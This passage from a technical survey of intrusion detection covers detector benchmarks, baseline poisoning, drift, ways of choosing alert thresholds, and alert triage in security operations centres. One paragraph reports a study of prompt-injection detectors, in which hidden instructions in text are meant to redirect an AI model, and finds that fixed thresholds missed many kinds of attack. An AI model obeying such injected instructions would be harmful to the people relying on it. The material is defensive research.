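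Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, ran Kitsune with its default settings on five datasets, and the results varied enormously. The last column of the table follows arithmetically from the accuracy, precision and detection rate they report:

| Dataset | Detection rate | Precision | Share of cases that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 21% | 2.2% | 3% |
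| CICIDS2017 | 98% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| BoT-IoT | 86% | 82% | 2% |
| Stratosphere | 90% | 99.8% | 8% |
| Mirai | 88% | 99.99% | 91% |

The same arithmetic gives a false positive rate of about 45% on CICIDS2017. On UNSW-NB15 it is about 29%, which is higher than the detection rate, so an alert there made an attack slightly less likely. The near-perfect precision on Mirai depends heavily on the base rate. With the same detection and false positive rates, precision would be around 1% if one packet in 100,000 belonged to an attack.

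Sampling may explain some of the poor results. When a dataset was too large, Hesford and colleagues used a random sample of it, which changes the packet rates and delays that Kitsune measures. Their ranking may also be unreliable. The detector with the best average score, a supervised neural network, had a detection rate of 100% on every dataset and a precision equal to its accuracy, as would a detector that called everything an attack.

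Simple methods have also held up well against newer, more complex ones. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) rebuilt five detectors that use neural networks to analyse a graph of the connections between machines, and compared them with a stripped-down version that scores each connection from its basic features. The simple version ranked first on two of the four datasets and ran up to 575 times faster than the slowest system. Two of the complex detectors ranked first on the other datasets, so complexity helped in some cases but not reliably.

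On individual machines, a monitor can check each event against an allowlist of the program names and paths seen during training, which takes one lookup per event. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared such a list with learned detectors that analyse which programs start which others and which files they touch. The list matched or beat the selected detectors on key measures across four datasets. It would not help against an intruder who uses only programs already on it.

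### Speed and memory on real hardware

Recent detectors score events quickly even on cheap machines. *FlowXpert* (2025) describes a detector for networks of connected devices, and *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes one for organisations that cannot afford commercial products. Both detectors score flows, which are records that each summarise one connection. Alemayehu and colleagues ran their detector for flooding attacks on an industrial gateway, a small computer that sits between a factory and its office network.

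| Detector | Hardware | Time to score | Rate or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS (Bhatia and colleagues) | 2.4 GHz Intel Core i9 | 0.02 microseconds per connection | 4,096 counters |
| *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* | Computer costing about $150–200 | 0.24–1.06 microseconds per flow | – |
| *FlowXpert* | Low-end machine | Under 7 microseconds per query | About 160,000 queries a second |
| Kitsune (Mirsky and colleagues) | Raspberry Pi 3B, one core | About 185 microseconds per packet | 5,400 packets a second |
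| Alemayehu and colleagues | Siemens gateway with 2 GB of memory | 2,900 microseconds per window of 16 flows | 345 windows a second on one thread; 31 MB |

The times are not directly comparable because scoring a packet, a flow and a window of flows takes different amounts of work. Most also exclude the time spent turning raw traffic into features.

Scoring time is also a poor guide to how soon an alert appears. Alemayehu and colleagues split the delay into three parts: waiting for the network equipment to issue a flow record, waiting for enough attack records to fill the window, and scoring. On their test network, which carried about 340 flows a second, filling a window of 16 records took up to 47 milliseconds and scoring took about 3. They did not measure the wait for a flow record. That wait is brief for a flood of short connections, but an attack that holds connections open may produce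 no record until a timer in the equipment runs out.

A monitor can avoid waiting by judging each packet by itself, with no stored history. *FSNIC* (2026), which builds the detector into a network card, compares this approach with one that uses stored history. The version without history had slightly fewer false positives but missed many more attacks.

Some detector designs would delay alerts on any hardware. Zhao and Hassan replayed traffic through 18 combinations of detector and dataset, and none could raise alerts as events arrived. Four of the five detectors they rebuilt divide traffic into snapshots that each cover a period of time. Changing only the snapshot length changed average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless events, by a mean of 38%.

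Attackers can also target a monitor's memory. Kitsune keeps statistics for every pair of communicating addresses and fits about 1,000 pairs in a megabyte. Mirsky and colleagues warn that an attacker could fill the memory by sending packets from random addresses, and they recommend a fixed limit. A sketch cannot run out of memory this way, but the extra addresses make its counts less accurate.

If traffic arrives faster than a monitor can process it, the monitor must drop packets or skip some checks. Lee, Stolfo and Chan (2004), in *A Data Mining Approach for Building Cost-Sensitive and Light Intrusion Detection Models*, treated this as a packing problem. Each check has a value and takes some processing time, and the monitor runs the most valuable set that fits in the time available. They modified two open-source monitors, Snort and Bro, to switch checks on and off as conditions changed. This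 is better than losing packets at random, though an attacker who generates a lot of traffic may still force the monitor to switch some checks off.

### Learning during an attack

A monitor that keeps updating its summary will include the attack in it, so the score can fall even if the attack continues at the same rate. In the MIDAS example, a pair of machines went from two connections a minute to 22 and scored 90. If they stay at 22, the score falls to 52 in the next minute and 35 in the one after, and it is below 7 ten minutes after the burst began.

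Kitsune avoids this by freezing its autoencoders once training ends, which works only if the training traffic was clean.

A second variant, MIDAS-F, keeps updating its baseline but filters out counts that score too high. It scores the current minute against a baseline that excludes that minute. At the end of the minute, it adds the count to the baseline only if the score was below a set limit, and otherwise adds the old average. In the example, the burst scores 200 under this variant's slightly different formula. With a limit of 100, the baseline would stay at two connections a minute, so the attack would keep scoring at least 200 for as long as it lasted.

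Filtering raised the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 on the 1998 data but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.85 on UNSW-NB15. Filtering can also cause repeated false alerts. In the example, if the 22 connections a minute come from a new backup system, the monitor will reject the new level every time and keep raising alerts.

### Slow poisoning of the baseline

Filtering does not help against an attacker who increases activity gradually, because no step scores high enough to be rejected. With a moving average, if activity rises by *c* each hour, the gap between new activity and the average settles at *c*/*α*. A slow enough rise therefore never produces a large gap, however high activity eventually gets.

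A baseline that does not adapt makes this harder. CUSUM with a fixed *k* adds up every excess over the allowance, so it will eventually detect a steady rise. A monitor can also compare current activity with both last week's activity and a frozen profile from several months ago.

Attackers can also manipulate an event's surroundings instead of its history. Zhao and Hassan tested this on the eight combinations of graph detector and dataset in which the detector had caught something. In three of them, adding two carefully chosen connections hid every attack connection the detector would otherwise have flagged.

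### Drift

A baseline that never adapts can become inaccurate as normal behavior drifts. If a new login system increases an account's harmless failures from two an hour to five, the CUSUM score with *k* = 4 rises by one each hour and triggers a false alert every 12 hours, if it resets to zero after each alert.

Drift can also make a detector raise fewer alerts. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) tested a classifier trained on UNSW-NB15 against new laboratory traffic. The classifier caught one of 105 attacks and raised no false alerts. The signature monitor Suricata caught 61 of the same attacks, with 97 false positives. The laboratory network differed from the training network in packet sizes, connection rates and mix of protocols. Although the test compared different networks rather than one network over time,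 drift could cause the same failure, and a team that tracked only false alerts would not notice it.

Problems that look like drift can have other causes. Alemayehu and colleagues set the neural half of their detector to a false positive rate of 1%, but the rate rose to 45% on traffic from a different day. They attribute most of the increase to one file whose records were in random order, which mixed attack records into windows labelled harmless.

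Monitors are usually retrained to correct for drift, but each round may also train them to treat an attack as normal. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median time from break-in to detection was 122 days. By then, a monitor retrained on the latest 90 days of activity would be using only data recorded during the intrusion. More frequent retraining protects against drift but makes poisoning easier, and the numbers alone don't show whether a change was legitimate.

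### Language models as detectors

A large language model could in principle make that judgment better, because it can read a command or a log entry as text and relate it to what the user was supposed to be doing. Cost is the main obstacle to using one on every event.

Alemayehu and colleagues' test network would produce about 29 million flow records a day at 340 flows a second. If a language model read 200 tokens (short pieces of text) per record at 10 cents per million tokens, the bill would be nearly $600 a day for one small network. The detector on the gateway uses 3.5 millijoules per decision above the gateway's idle power, or about 0.03 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs less than a cent. The gateway also lacks the memory for a large model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 GB at one byte per parameter, four times the gateway's total memory.

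If the language model took a second per verdict, the delay would be short even compared with the 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike recorded. The model would still be more than 300 times slower than the gateway's detector, and 340 requests would be in progress at any moment.

Letting a lightweight monitor score every record and send only the highest-scoring ones to a language model is much cheaper than running the language model on everything. If the monitor forwards one record in 1,000, the language model can process ten times as much context for each and still cost about $6 a day. However, the language model never receives the attacks that the monitor misses, so if the monitor catches 80% of attacks, the two together cannot catch more than 80%.

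## How an alert threshold is chosen

The same anomaly scores can produce ten alerts a day or ten thousand, depending on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alerts. Teams set the threshold by limiting total cost, the false positive rate, the number of alerts, or the share of alerts that are false.

### Weighing the cost of a check against the loss it averts

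Suppose that checking an alert costs *C*, and that checking a real one averts a loss of *L*. If an event has probability *p* of belonging to an attack, a check saves *pL* on average. It is therefore worth making when

*p* > *C*/*L*

The rule assumes that the company knows both costs, that *p* is accurate, and that one check does not delay another.

If we assume that a check costs the company with 10,000 machines $50 and that catching its one intrusion a year averts $5 million in losses, the cutoff is 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%. The company's monitor has a precision of about 0.01%, ten times the cutoff. Checking the monitor's 8,760 false alerts costs $438,000 a year, but the monitor averts $4.5 million a year on average, so it easily pays for itself.

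Now suppose a lower threshold would raise the detection rate from 0.90 to 0.98 and the false positive rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The company would get 78,840 more false alerts, which would cost $3.9 million to check. The extra detection is worth only 0.08 × $5 million, or $0.4 million, so the company should keep the higher threshold.

The least suspicious alerts that a threshold lets through must themselves meet the precision cutoff. A team that checked only overall precision could wrongly choose the looser threshold, because overall precision there is 0.0011%, just above the cutoff, and the monitor still saves about $0.5 million a year. But only about one in a million (0.0001%) of the added alerts is real, which is a tenth of the cutoff.

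A check also has to come in time. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, include this in a formula that they applied to hospital notes and consumer complaints:

share of losses saved = *d* × (*e* − *k*/precision)

Here *d* is the detection rate, *e* is the chance that acting on a real alert prevents the loss, and *k* is the cost of acting divided by the loss. With *e* = 1, the company saves 81% of its losses at the strict threshold and 10% at the loose one. If half of the checks come too late, *e* is 0.5 and the monitor saves money only if precision exceeds 0.002%, so the loose threshold would lose money.

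A more expensive response needs a higher threshold. If automatically disconnecting a machine costs $5,000 in lost work, the monitor should do it only when the probability of attack exceeds 0.1%, a hundred times the cutoff for a $50 check.

### Fixing the false positive rate

A team that cannot estimate the cost of an intrusion can instead set a maximum false positive rate and maximize the detection rate within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that, by their lemma, the best test raises an alert when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds a constant. The team sets this constant so that the false positive rate just meets the limit.

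The cost rule has the same form. For rare attacks, its constant is the odds against an attack multiplied by *C*/*L*. In the running example, this is 87.6 million divided by 100,000, or 876, so the company should check any window whose evidence is at least 876 times as likely during an attack as during normal activity.

The two rules have the same form, so choosing a limit on false positives implies a judgment about costs. Suppose the company can choose between a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a rate of 1 in 1,000, and no monitor. If each check costs $50 and there is one intrusion a year, 1 in 10,000 is the cheapest choice only if catching the intrusion prevents between about $487,000 and $49 million in losses. Alemayehu and colleagues make the same point about their detector for flooding attacks, but note that operators can state a false positive budget directly.

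The team sets the threshold by ranking the scores of known harmless windows. With 20,000 windows and a false positive budget of 1%, the threshold goes just above the 201st-highest score, so that 200 windows exceed it. The true false positive rate then averages about 1% but exceeds the budget about half the time, because the sample may contain unusually low scores. To reduce the chance of exceeding the budget to 5%, the team would raise the threshold until only 176 windows exceed it. This lowers the expected rate from 1.005% to 0.885%, but the detector would probably miss some attacks it would otherwise have caught.

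This calculation assumes that windows are independent. Real windows overlap and come from the same few recordings, so they carry less information than the same number of independent windows. In one of the team's datasets, 469,029 test windows carried about as much information as 25,000 independent ones.

### Fixing the number of alerts

A team can also start from the number of alerts it has time to check, *B*, and investigate the *B* highest-scoring events. For the company, ten alerts a day would mean 3,650 a year and a false positive rate of about 1 in 24,000. Checking these instead of 8,760 false alerts would save about $255,000 a year, which is worthwhile only if the detection rate falls by less than about five percentage points.

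An alert budget keeps the workload steady, but it makes the threshold depend on what else happened that day. A serious alert may fall below the threshold on a busy day, even though analysts check events that barely stand out when it is quiet.

A further problem for a live monitor is that the day's highest scores are not known until the day ends. Moon and colleagues replayed detector scores in two-hour blocks with a cap on the number of alerts. On one dataset, four out of five trained copies of a detector agreed on two alerts that pointed to an attack, but a cap of ten discarded both because earlier alerts had filled the queue. On another dataset, a cap of ten kept the alerts for both attacks, while a cap of five missed both.

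These two cases do not give a general failure rate, but they suggest that an attacker could get past a capped monitor by first setting off enough false alerts to reach its cap. The team can make this harder by letting a new alert displace a lower-scoring one that nobody has checked yet.

### Extrapolating from the highest normal scores

A team can use extreme value theory to set a threshold for a false positive rate of 1 in 100 million without collecting 100 million harmless scores. It fits a curve to the highest of the harmless scores it has and extends the curve beyond the data. After the North Sea flood of 1953, scientists used this theory to work out how high dikes in the Netherlands should be.

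Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, turned it into a streaming method called SPOT:

1. SPOT takes about 1,000 initial scores and sets a preliminary threshold *t*, usually at their 98th percentile.
2. It measures how far each score above *t* exceeds it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. The fit has a scale *σ* and a shape *γ*. A larger *γ* means that very high scores are more common.
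3. It calculates the final threshold *z* for a chosen risk *q*, the probability that a normal score exceeds *z*.
4. It flags new scores above *z* and leaves them out of the fit. Scores between *t* and *z* refine the fit.

If *N*ₜ of the *n* scores so far exceed *t*, the final threshold is

*z* = *t* + (*σ*/*γ*) × (*r*⁻ᵞ − 1), where *r* = *qn*/*N*ₜ

When *γ* is zero, this becomes *t* + *σ* log(1/*r*), using the natural logarithm. Suppose that 20 of the first 1,000 scores exceed *t* = 5, and that *σ* = 1. The threshold then depends on *γ* as follows:

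| Shape *γ* | Threshold for a risk of 1 in 10,000 | Threshold for a risk of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 37.7 |
| 0.2 | 14.4 | 91.0 |

With only 20 excesses, the standard error of *γ* is about 0.25, so the same data could easily fit all three rows. The uncertainty is tolerable at 1 in 10,000 but very large at 1 in 100 million. More data reduces it, as long as normal activity stays the same.

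SPOT assumes that scores are independent and that their distribution does not change. A variant, DSPOT, first subtracts a moving average of recent normal values, which allows for gradual drift.

Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on recorded internet traffic by tracking the share of packets that requested a new connection, which rises when an attacker scans a network. They calibrated it on 1,000 windows of 50 milliseconds from one day and ran it on the next day's recording. It caught 86% of the attack traffic, with a false positive rate below 4%. The chosen risk, *q*, was 1 in 10,000 per window, but the detection and false positive rates were measured on the traffic flows inside the windows, so a team cannot infer from *q* how much harmless traffic the method will flag.

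*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) describes the risk level as a target, not a guaranteed false positive rate. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach rates too low to estimate by counting, but tests it only at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

### Conformal p-values and the share of false alerts

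Conformal methods give a firmer guarantee because they do not extrapolate. They compare each new score with the scores of *n* harmless cases that the detector did not train on:

*p*-value = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 of 999 harmless cases score at least as high as a new event, the event's *p*-value is 0.005. A monitor that alerts whenever the *p*-value is at most *α* flags a harmless event with probability at most *α*. This guarantee holds for any detector, however bad, and any distribution of scores. It requires exchangeability, meaning that a new harmless event is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones.

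The guarantee also averages over all the harmless samples the team might have collected, so the false positive rate with any one sample can exceed the target. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that with 1,600 harmless cases and a target of 1%, the true rate may well exceed 1.5%. Their correction holds for most samples, but it raises the *p*-values, so the detector catches fewer attacks.

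With *n* harmless examples, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the amount of harmless data limits how strict the threshold can be. Using the highest harmless score as the threshold means alerting only at this smallest value. When Moon and colleagues recalibrated one detector this way on small random samples of its harmless data, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, with the same model and test data.

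In industrial plants, conformal thresholds can allow too many false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) cites a view that even one false alarm every six months may be too many. Keeping to that limit would require a false positive rate near 1 in a million, about a thousandth of the lowest rate the paper's conformal thresholds could achieve.

Conformal *p*-values can also be used to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false, which seems to address the base-rate problem directly. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the *m* *p*-values in a batch from lowest to highest. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most *kα*/*m*, and raises alerts on the events with the *k* lowest values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below *α*, provided that harmless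 events are independent of one another and of the calibration data.

The company scores 240,000 windows a day. With a target of 10%, a single attack window needs a *p*-value of at most 0.1/240,000 to raise an alert by itself. To produce a *p*-value that low, the company would need 2.4 million harmless windows, or ten days of data. With only one day of data, the procedure would raise no alert unless at least ten windows reached the lowest possible *p*-value together, so an intrusion visible in only one window could not trigger an alert by itself, however strange it looked.

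Even with enough data, the guarantee covers only the daily average share of false alerts, so an analyst who receives an alert still has good reason to expect a false one. On a day without an attack, every alert is false, so the share of false alerts is 100% if there are any alerts and 0% if there are none. A false discovery rate of 10% therefore allows false alerts on one in ten such days, or about 36 days a year. The company has only one day a year with a real intrusion, so at that rate, at most about one in 37 days with alerts would include a real intrusion.

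*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of alerts that are false in a particular batch, not just the average share across batches. Even with such a bound, every alert in a batch without attacks is false.

### No guarantee about missed attacks

Extreme value and conformal methods set a threshold using only normal data, so they provide no estimate of how many attacks will score below it. A detector that assigned random scores would still satisfy the conformal guarantee. With *α* at 1 in 10,000, it would flag one in 10,000 harmless events and the same share of attacks, missing 99.99% of them. Controlling the false discovery rate does not ensure detection either, because a monitor that never raises an alert has no false discoveries. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, likewise distinguish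 the validity of *p*-values from the detector's ability to find anomalies.

Real detectors can fail in this way even when they rank attacks well overall. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* describes two datasets in which malicious processes tended to score higher than harmless ones, which can produce a high AUROC. But the scores overlapped, and at a conservative threshold the detectors found almost none of the malicious processes.

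Attacks can also change after the team has set the threshold. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts and kept it fixed. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% across kinds of attack. The detectors gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of at most about 1%, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

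A team can estimate the miss rate by testing the monitor on known attacks, but the estimate applies only to future attacks that resemble them. Attackers may change their methods to evade the monitor, whereas normal activity does not change for that reason.

### Trading delay against false alarms

A monitor that accumulates evidence, such as the CUSUM test for failed logins, can also reduce false alarms by waiting longer. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews the theory, which measures false alarms by the average time to a false alarm, *T*. This is the average number of observations before the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong.

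In the standard version of CUSUM, each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the sum. A threshold of log *T* guarantees an average time to a false alarm of at least *T*. When *T* is large, the average delay in detecting an attack is about

delay = log *T* / *I*

where *I* is the average amount that each observation adds during an attack. No other method can do much better in the worst case.

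Suppose an account averages two failed logins an hour normally and five during an attack, and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. The test is then the earlier CUSUM with an allowance *k* of about 3.3, and *I* is 1.58 per hour. If the company monitors 10,000 such accounts, the trade looks like this:

| False alarms across the company | Average time to a false alarm per account | Approximate delay |
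|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 10,000 hours | 5.8 hours |
| One a day | 240,000 hours | 7.8 hours |
| One a year | 87.6 million hours | 11.6 hours |

Cutting false alarms from 8,760 a year to one only doubles the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of *T*. The longer delay is worth accepting when the intruder is a spy who stays for months. None of the settings in the table is fast enough to stop a criminal who moves to another machine in 29 minutes.

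The calculation also assumes that the attack matches the pattern the monitor was built to detect. If the attacker causes only three failures an hour, the sum tends to fall instead of rise, and the delay can be far longer.

When speed matters most, a team can accept many false alarms and filter them afterwards. Tartakovsky, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2012), in *Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods*, took this approach with a recorded attack that flooded a University of Michigan chat server with connection requests. They counted connections every 20 milliseconds and set the average time to a false alarm at about ten seconds. The attack started about 550 seconds into the recording, so around 55 false alarms would be expected before it. The monitor detected the attack after a very short delay. They suggest using a second system to confirm which alarms are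 real attacks, because no person could check thousands of alarms a day.

Some researchers have preferred the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure to CUSUM for this setting. CUSUM measures the evidence for an attack using its most likely starting time, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence over all possible starting times. Shiryaev–Roberts gives the shortest average delay when an attack comes after a long run of false alarms, if the distributions of the data before and during the attack are both known.

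The harm from waiting may also grow faster than the delay. An intruder who controls two machines can use both to reach others, so the damage might double every hour. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM for delay penalties that multiply by *β* with each observation. It adds log *β* to the sum each time. For damage that doubles hourly, this adds about 0.69 an hour. The team then has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms as rare as before.

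Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a different guarantee, which limits the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm. The monitor turns a stream of conformal *p*-values into a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, and raises an alarm when that measure reaches *λ*. If normal activity never changes, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/*λ*, however long the monitor runs. With *λ* = 100 on each of 10,000 machines, the company should expect at most 100 false alarms in total. But the monitor detects any lasting change in activity, so new software could trigger an alarm as readily as an intruder.

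### When losses are rare and very large

The cost rule needs two numbers that companies do not know well: how often serious intrusions happen, and how much each would cost. If the monitor's scores stay the same, only their product affects the best threshold. The table shows the cheapest of the company's three options, where "strict" is a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, "loose" is 1 in 1,000, and "none" means not running the monitor:

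| Frequency of intrusions | $5 million averted | $50 million averted | $500 million averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | Strict | Loose | Loose |
| One in 10 years | Strict | Strict | Loose |
| One in 100 years | None | Strict | Strict |

The strict threshold is best when the avoidable loss averages between about $487,000 and $49 million a year. The uncertainty about the frequency of intrusions is even wider than this range. If a company has found one serious intrusion in ten years, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400 years to more than one every two years. Undiscovered intrusions would make the true rate higher still. AI assistance could also raise it. At ten intrusions a year and $5 million each, the loose threshold would just become the better choice.

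The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate. The average cost of a breach in IBM's 2025 survey of affected organisations was $4.44 million, close to the $5 million in the running example. But UnitedHealth Group reported that the 2024 ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare cost it about $3.1 billion that year, roughly 700 times the survey average. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, including losses at suppliers and dealers.

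Losses like these suggest a heavy tail, in which the probability of exceeding a large amount *x* falls only as a power of *x*, roughly in proportion to *x* to the power −1/*γ* in Siffer and colleagues' notation. Suppose that every intrusion costs at least $455,000 and that the exponent is −1.1 (an illustration, not an estimate from loss data). Half of intrusions then cost less than $860,000, but the average is $5 million. Only about one intrusion in 4,750 costs more than $1 billion, but these intrusions account for almost half of that average.

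The average is also sensitive to the power. If the power is −1.2 instead of −1.1, the average loss falls to $2.7 million. If it is −1.05, the average rises to $9.5 million. Estimating the power with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 480 recorded losses, and a company with one intrusion a year will never have that many. It can use other companies' losses, but those companies may be in different kinds of business and often keep their losses private. Banks have much better data on card fraud, which happens often and usually in limited amounts.

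A very large loss can change the best threshold even if it is very rare. If an avoidable $3 billion loss happens once in 100 years, it averages $30 million a year, and the strict threshold is still best. If it happens once in 50 years, it averages $60 million a year, and the loose threshold is cheaper. No company could tell these two frequencies apart from its own records.

Choosing the wrong threshold near the boundary costs little compared with the losses at stake. Keeping the strict threshold wastes about $0.9 million a year if the true average is $60 million, and loosening it wastes about $1.5 million a year if the true average is $30 million. A company can calculate the cost of each threshold over a range of plausible frequencies and losses, and avoid any that would be very expensive anywhere in that range.

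There are two reasons to set the threshold lower than the company's average costs imply. First, a company bankrupted by one loss has no later, quieter years to offset it. Second, if much of the damage falls on customers and suppliers, a company that counts only its own losses will check too few alerts.

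## What happens after an alert is raised

In a large organisation, alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that investigates them. In a first step called triage, junior analysts look at each alert and either close it or escalate it to a more experienced colleague. Often nobody looks at a closed alert again, so analysts can miss an attack that the monitor detected.

### What alert queues contain

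Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its security operations centre has nine members and watches over more than 17,000 users. The network monitor raised about 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2020. After the centre improved its rules and began blocking some attackers automatically, the number fell to just under 25,000 a day. Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from this later period by cause:

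| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert whose rule correctly matched activity that turned out to be legitimate. The centre had hired outside firms to test its defences, and their scans alone caused 2.7 million of these alerts.

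About one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, which is close to the 0.01% precision of the hypothetical company's monitor. Even that rate is inflated by a single break-in, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks. In that break-in, the attacker took over a database server and used it to scan other networks. The period's two other successful attacks produced 13 alerts between them, or about one in a million of all alerts.

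Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert, so better triage would not have caught them. In three of them, the intruder used a stolen account to take a small amount of data or send a few phishing emails. In the fourth, the intruder mined cryptocurrency.

The supercomputing centre's network is unusually open, so other organisations will have a different mix. But *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) found a similar imbalance at a commercial security operations centre. Two of its customers generated about 30 million alerts in 390 days, and the centre reported 42 incidents, or about one for every 700,000 alerts.

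### False alarms and benign triggers

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes its title from an analyst who said that 99% of the alarms at one centre were false positives, but that the team still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres and found that the figure mostly reflected benign triggers.

The interviewees used "false alarm" to mean a mistake by the detector. One had a customer that sold "drop tables", a kind of furniture, and each sale set off an alarm for database attacks because "drop table" is also a database command. A better rule would fix that. A benign trigger, by contrast, comes from a rule that worked as intended. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will keep finding them at a company that has decided to go on using them.

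False alarms and benign triggers both lower precision, but a more accurate detector removes only the false alarms. To dismiss a benign trigger, an analyst needs information about the organisation that is often missing from the logs. One interviewee's team investigated a large amount of unusual traffic and learned that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

### How false alerts affect analysts

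There is now at least one experiment on Axelsson's worry that false alarms would stop analysts from taking alarms seriously. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists. They judged alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. Each volunteer saw 50 alarms. For one group 25 of these were real, and for the other only seven were. The medians were:

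| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms did not miss significantly more attacks. Its precision was much lower, but most of that difference probably comes from the base rate. Someone who escalated 83% of real alarms and 21% of false ones in both groups would have a precision of 80% in the group with fewer false alarms and 39% in the group with more. The latter group may have taken longer because it distrusted the alarms, or because false alarms take longer to judge.

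An hour-long session cannot show how months of false alarms affect people, and a false-alarm rate of 86% is low compared with real queues. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people did miss more malicious emails when 99% of the messages were harmless.

The volunteers in the second group took about 21 seconds per alarm. At that speed, reviewing the 13,764 alerts a day that remained after automatic blocking at the supercomputing centre would take its nine-person team about nine hours each, seven days a week. Real investigations take longer, so a team that size cannot look into every alert separately.

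Analysts also take shortcuts. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) watched five junior analysts at a commercial centre think aloud through 400 investigations. Each batch of 20 alerts contained one recorded attack that the researchers had replayed into the centre's systems. The analysts often relied on assumptions and reached a verdict without looking at all the relevant evidence. Four other analysts tried a tool that gathered the evidence for them. On attack alerts, they collected more of the relevant information in fewer steps, though this test covered only 36 investigations.

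### Quietening noisy rules

The usual remedy for a noisy rule is an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular harmless case. For example, a rule that flags programs reading the memory where Windows keeps passwords might exclude an antivirus product that routinely reads that memory.

Companies seldom publish their detection rules, so *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection that many organisations draw on. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions persist because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack method as on rules with backups, although only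 71 exclusions were in the first group.

An exclusion that removed half of the hypothetical company's 8,760 false alerts would save $219,000 a year at $50 a check. If the company faces one intrusion a year with $5 million at stake, the exclusion is worthwhile as long as it lowers the detection rate by less than 4.4 percentage points.

The loss in detection is harder to estimate, because attackers can choose to hide behind an exclusion. An attacker could satisfy about 64% of the file-path exclusions in SigmaHQ by giving the right name to a program with no special privileges. An exclusion that would hide 1% of past attacks could therefore hide every attack by someone who has read the rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not measure how many real attacks the exclusions had hidden.

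Teams can also rewrite the rule. At the commercial centre, about 80% of the rules that fired averaged less than one alert a day, and a small minority produced most of the work. Teuwen and Zambon inspected 54 noisy rules and found that many could be more specific. One rule raised an alert whenever someone requested the administrator page of the web product ColdFusion, even on servers that did not run it. Checking whether the server granted the request would remove most of those alerts.

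They drew up six design principles and compared 182 rules to see which mattered. Rules made significantly more work if they:

- relied on an indirect sign of an attack, such as the name a program gives itself when it connects to a website
- did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones
- did not limit repeated alerts

But rules written to catch variants of an attack, by matching a more general feature of it, also made more work, so wider coverage comes with some noise.

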